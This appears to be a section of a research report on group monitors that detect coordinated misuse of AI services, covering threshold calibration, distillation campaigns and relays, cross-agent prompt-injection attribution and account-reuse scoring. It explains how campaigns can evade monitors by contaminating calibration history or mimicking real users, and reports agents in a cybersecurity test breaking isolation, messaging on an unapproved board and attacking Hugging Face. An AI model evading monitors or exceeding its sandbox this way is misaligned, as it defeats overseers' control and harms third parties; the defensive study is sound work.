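A group monitor, unlike a detector that scores single prompts, needs a calibration set that keeps real groups together. If an operator builds artificial "normal" weeks by drawing individual accounts at random from the past, this splits up homework classes and company teams. The artificial weeks then look less coordinated than real ones, so the threshold ends up too low and the monitor keeps flagging harmless groups.

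Khilar calibrates on whole past weeks and compares each with the four weeks before it. A threshold set once on early weeks fired in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, when the target was 1%. Even with whole-week calibration, most of the other tests in the study raised too many false alarms on full weekly populations, at rates between 2.9% and 14.2%. Khilar advises operators to expect about twice the intended false alarm rate.

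Whole weeks of data also accumulate slowly. One version raised no false alarms in 960 tests on the development weeks. If those tests were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate was below about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and tests from the same week share its holidays, deadlines and trends. If we count weeks instead of tests, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

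Coordination among harmless users also changes over time. Khilar measured how much more closely accounts moved together in real weeks than in shuffled ones, and found a ratio of 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. Operators would have to keep measuring this ratio on their own traffic, since a monitor that worked last year could become unreliable if harmless users are much more coordinated this year.

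Misuse in the calibration history does more damage here than in the single-prompt case. A threshold with a 1% target sits at the 99th percentile of past scores, so once more than 1% of those scores come from weeks that contain a campaign, that campaign's scores determine the threshold. When a campaign grew slowly through the calibration weeks, detection by the direction-only version fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two versions caught almost nothing. Khilar considers this the most serious threat to every monitor in the study. The suggested protection is to keep frozen copies of older reference data alongside the updated ones and to investigate when the threshold drifts.

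### Campaigns reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach.

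TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* adds that the accounts went through commercial services that resell access to AI models. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Two later cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. As Khilar summarises them, they are almost opposites:

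| | Largest distillation campaign | Relay of customers' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | More than 151 million | Almost 300,000 |
| Accounts | More than 3,500 | 5,380 |
| Duration | Three months | Ten days |
| Per account per day | Several hundred | About six |
| Content | One fixed prompt shared by all the accounts | Requests from real customers |

A relay passes on requests from its own customers and saves the answers. Because real users write the prompts, the relay's owner doesn't have to write convincing imitations.

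We can only infer how a density detector would have scored this traffic. The largest campaign sent about 1.6 million exchanges a day. If the operator regularly added recent traffic to the reference set, each new exchange would have had many near-copies there and looked ordinary. With a clean reference set from before the campaign, an unusual fixed prompt might have scored high every time, producing about 1.6 million flags a day until someone grouped them. In either case, counting exact or near-exact copies would have found the campaign faster, and Anthropic did link the accounts through their shared prompt.

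The relay would probably have gone unnoticed, because each request came from a real person with an ordinary purpose and six requests a day from one account is unremarkable. If a relay's traffic matches that of real users exactly, the α/π limit applies to group monitors as well. But the match may not be exact. A relay that sends several people's requests through one account might switch between unrelated subjects more than one person would, and a relay that forwards only its most valuable requests would have an unusual mix of topics. Khilar didn't simulate relays and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

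AI agents can also form such a group. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that in July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages and files on an unapproved board.

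Again by inference, comparing these agents with each other would have been a poor way to find the problem, because most of them (58%) were involved in attacking. Hodoscope's comparison of groups has the same weakness when every group misbehaves equally. Comparing the agents with a reference set from earlier, uneventful tests would have given a better chance of finding the problem, since messages between isolated agents should have had few neighbours there.

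### Evidence that links accounts and sessions

Companies usually try to connect suspicious accounts through payment details, network addresses and device records before they study the prompts. A shared payment card connects two accounts even if their prompts are very different. But a careful attacker can avoid leaving such traces, and a shared network address doesn't prove a common purpose, because everyone in an office or university may use the same one.

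Partial evidence of this kind can make a group monitor much more useful. In one of Khilar's tests, the program was given 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if payment or network records had already exposed them. It then searched for others that moved in the same direction and recovered 96–100% of all the colluders. The result is optimistic because Khilar used the correct answers to choose the thresholds and gave the program the number of colluders to find. It still suggests that prompts are better for finding more members of a known group than for discovering a new one.

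Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, study an attacker who plants similar malicious instructions for several AI agents that belong to different teams. A coding agent might encounter one version in a code comment, and a customer-support agent might encounter a reworded version a few minutes later. Each team sees one odd session and closes the case. The researchers assume that all the agents' traffic passes through a shared gateway that records prompts, tool calls and times, and they try to identify sessions that belong to the same campaign.

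The method compares two sessions by tool use, writing style and timing. It checks whether the agents used similar sequences of tools and reacted to errors in the same way, whether the prompts share short strings of letters and punctuation, and whether the pauses between tool calls are similar. It then combines the three similarities with fixed weights of 0.6 for tools, 0.4 for writing style and 0 for timing. Two sessions with a similarity of 0.8 for tools and 0.5 for style would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

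| Evidence | AUROC for linking sessions |
|---|---|
| Tools and writing style together | 0.82 |
| Tool sequences alone | 0.78 |
| Writing style alone | 0.71 |
| Timing alone | 0.56 |
| Best detector of single attacks, adapted to the task | 0.52 |
| Best language-model judge, reading sessions in batches | 0.51 |

AUROC here is the chance that a pair of sessions from the same campaign scores higher than a pair from different campaigns. The detectors of single attacks did little better than guessing because two unrelated sessions can be equally suspicious. Outlier scores have the same weakness. A cipher prompt and an odd file upload may both score 5.0, but the matching scores are not evidence that one person is behind both.

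Timing received no weight because it didn't improve the results. But the sessions were synthetic, and artificial delays may contain less information than real ones. Park and colleagues don't claim that timing is useless elsewhere.

The headline result probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because language models generated the sessions and each imaginary attacker had a characteristic writing style. When the method had to distinguish sessions by the same attacker in different styles from sessions by different attackers in the same style, AUROC fell to 0.60. Writing style alone scored 0.27, well below guessing, while tool sequences alone still reached 0.69. When the researchers ran sessions through two real agent frameworks, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.71.

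Comparing every pair of sessions would also produce many false matches. A thousand sessions form 499,500 pairs. If an AUROC of 0.82 held for all of them, about 90,000 unrelated pairs would outrank a typical true pair. Harmless sessions from people with similar jobs also formed clusters, just as prompts from students working on the same homework do. Park and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only sessions that another detector has already flagged, and passing the results to analysts instead of blocking anything automatically. They also warn that a record of someone's writing style is sensitive because it can identify a person or a team.

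Repeated use of the same accounts is another possible link. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, study groups that manipulate product ratings. Their method first measures how far a product's ratings in some period depart from their usual pattern, without looking at who posted them. It subtracts the departure that chance alone would produce, so the result can be positive or negative. Only then does it add up the results for every account that took part:

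account score = sum over periods of (number of reviews the account posted × departure in that period)

Suppose an account posts one review in each of four periods, with departures of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. Its score is 0.8. An equally active customer who posts in periods with departures of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 scores 0. Activity alone doesn't raise the score, but repeatedly posting in periods with positive departures does.

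Guo and colleagues added artificial manipulation to historical Amazon reviews. They kept the manipulated reviews the same and varied only how often each account was reused. AUROC rose from 0.50 with little reuse to 0.80 with more. In a test that contained both kinds of coordination, combining the score with a measure of which accounts repeatedly act together raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.87.

A prompt service could try the same approach by measuring weekly changes in each account's mix of topics, though none of these studies tested this. It wouldn't catch accounts used once and discarded, which Guo and colleagues exclude from their study. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, the average account sent hundreds of prompts, so there may have been enough history for the approach to work. But when a network replaces a banned account, the new one starts with no history.

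An operator can also test a suspicious group of accounts directly. Khilar suggests slowing the group down during randomly chosen periods and watching whether the same work moves to other accounts. Because the operator chooses the periods, changes in public behaviour or a contaminated history can't produce the same pattern by accident. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work elsewhere. But it took twelve weeks, slowed down any innocent customer in the group, and falsely flagged 82–98% of harmless teams that had their own backup accounts.
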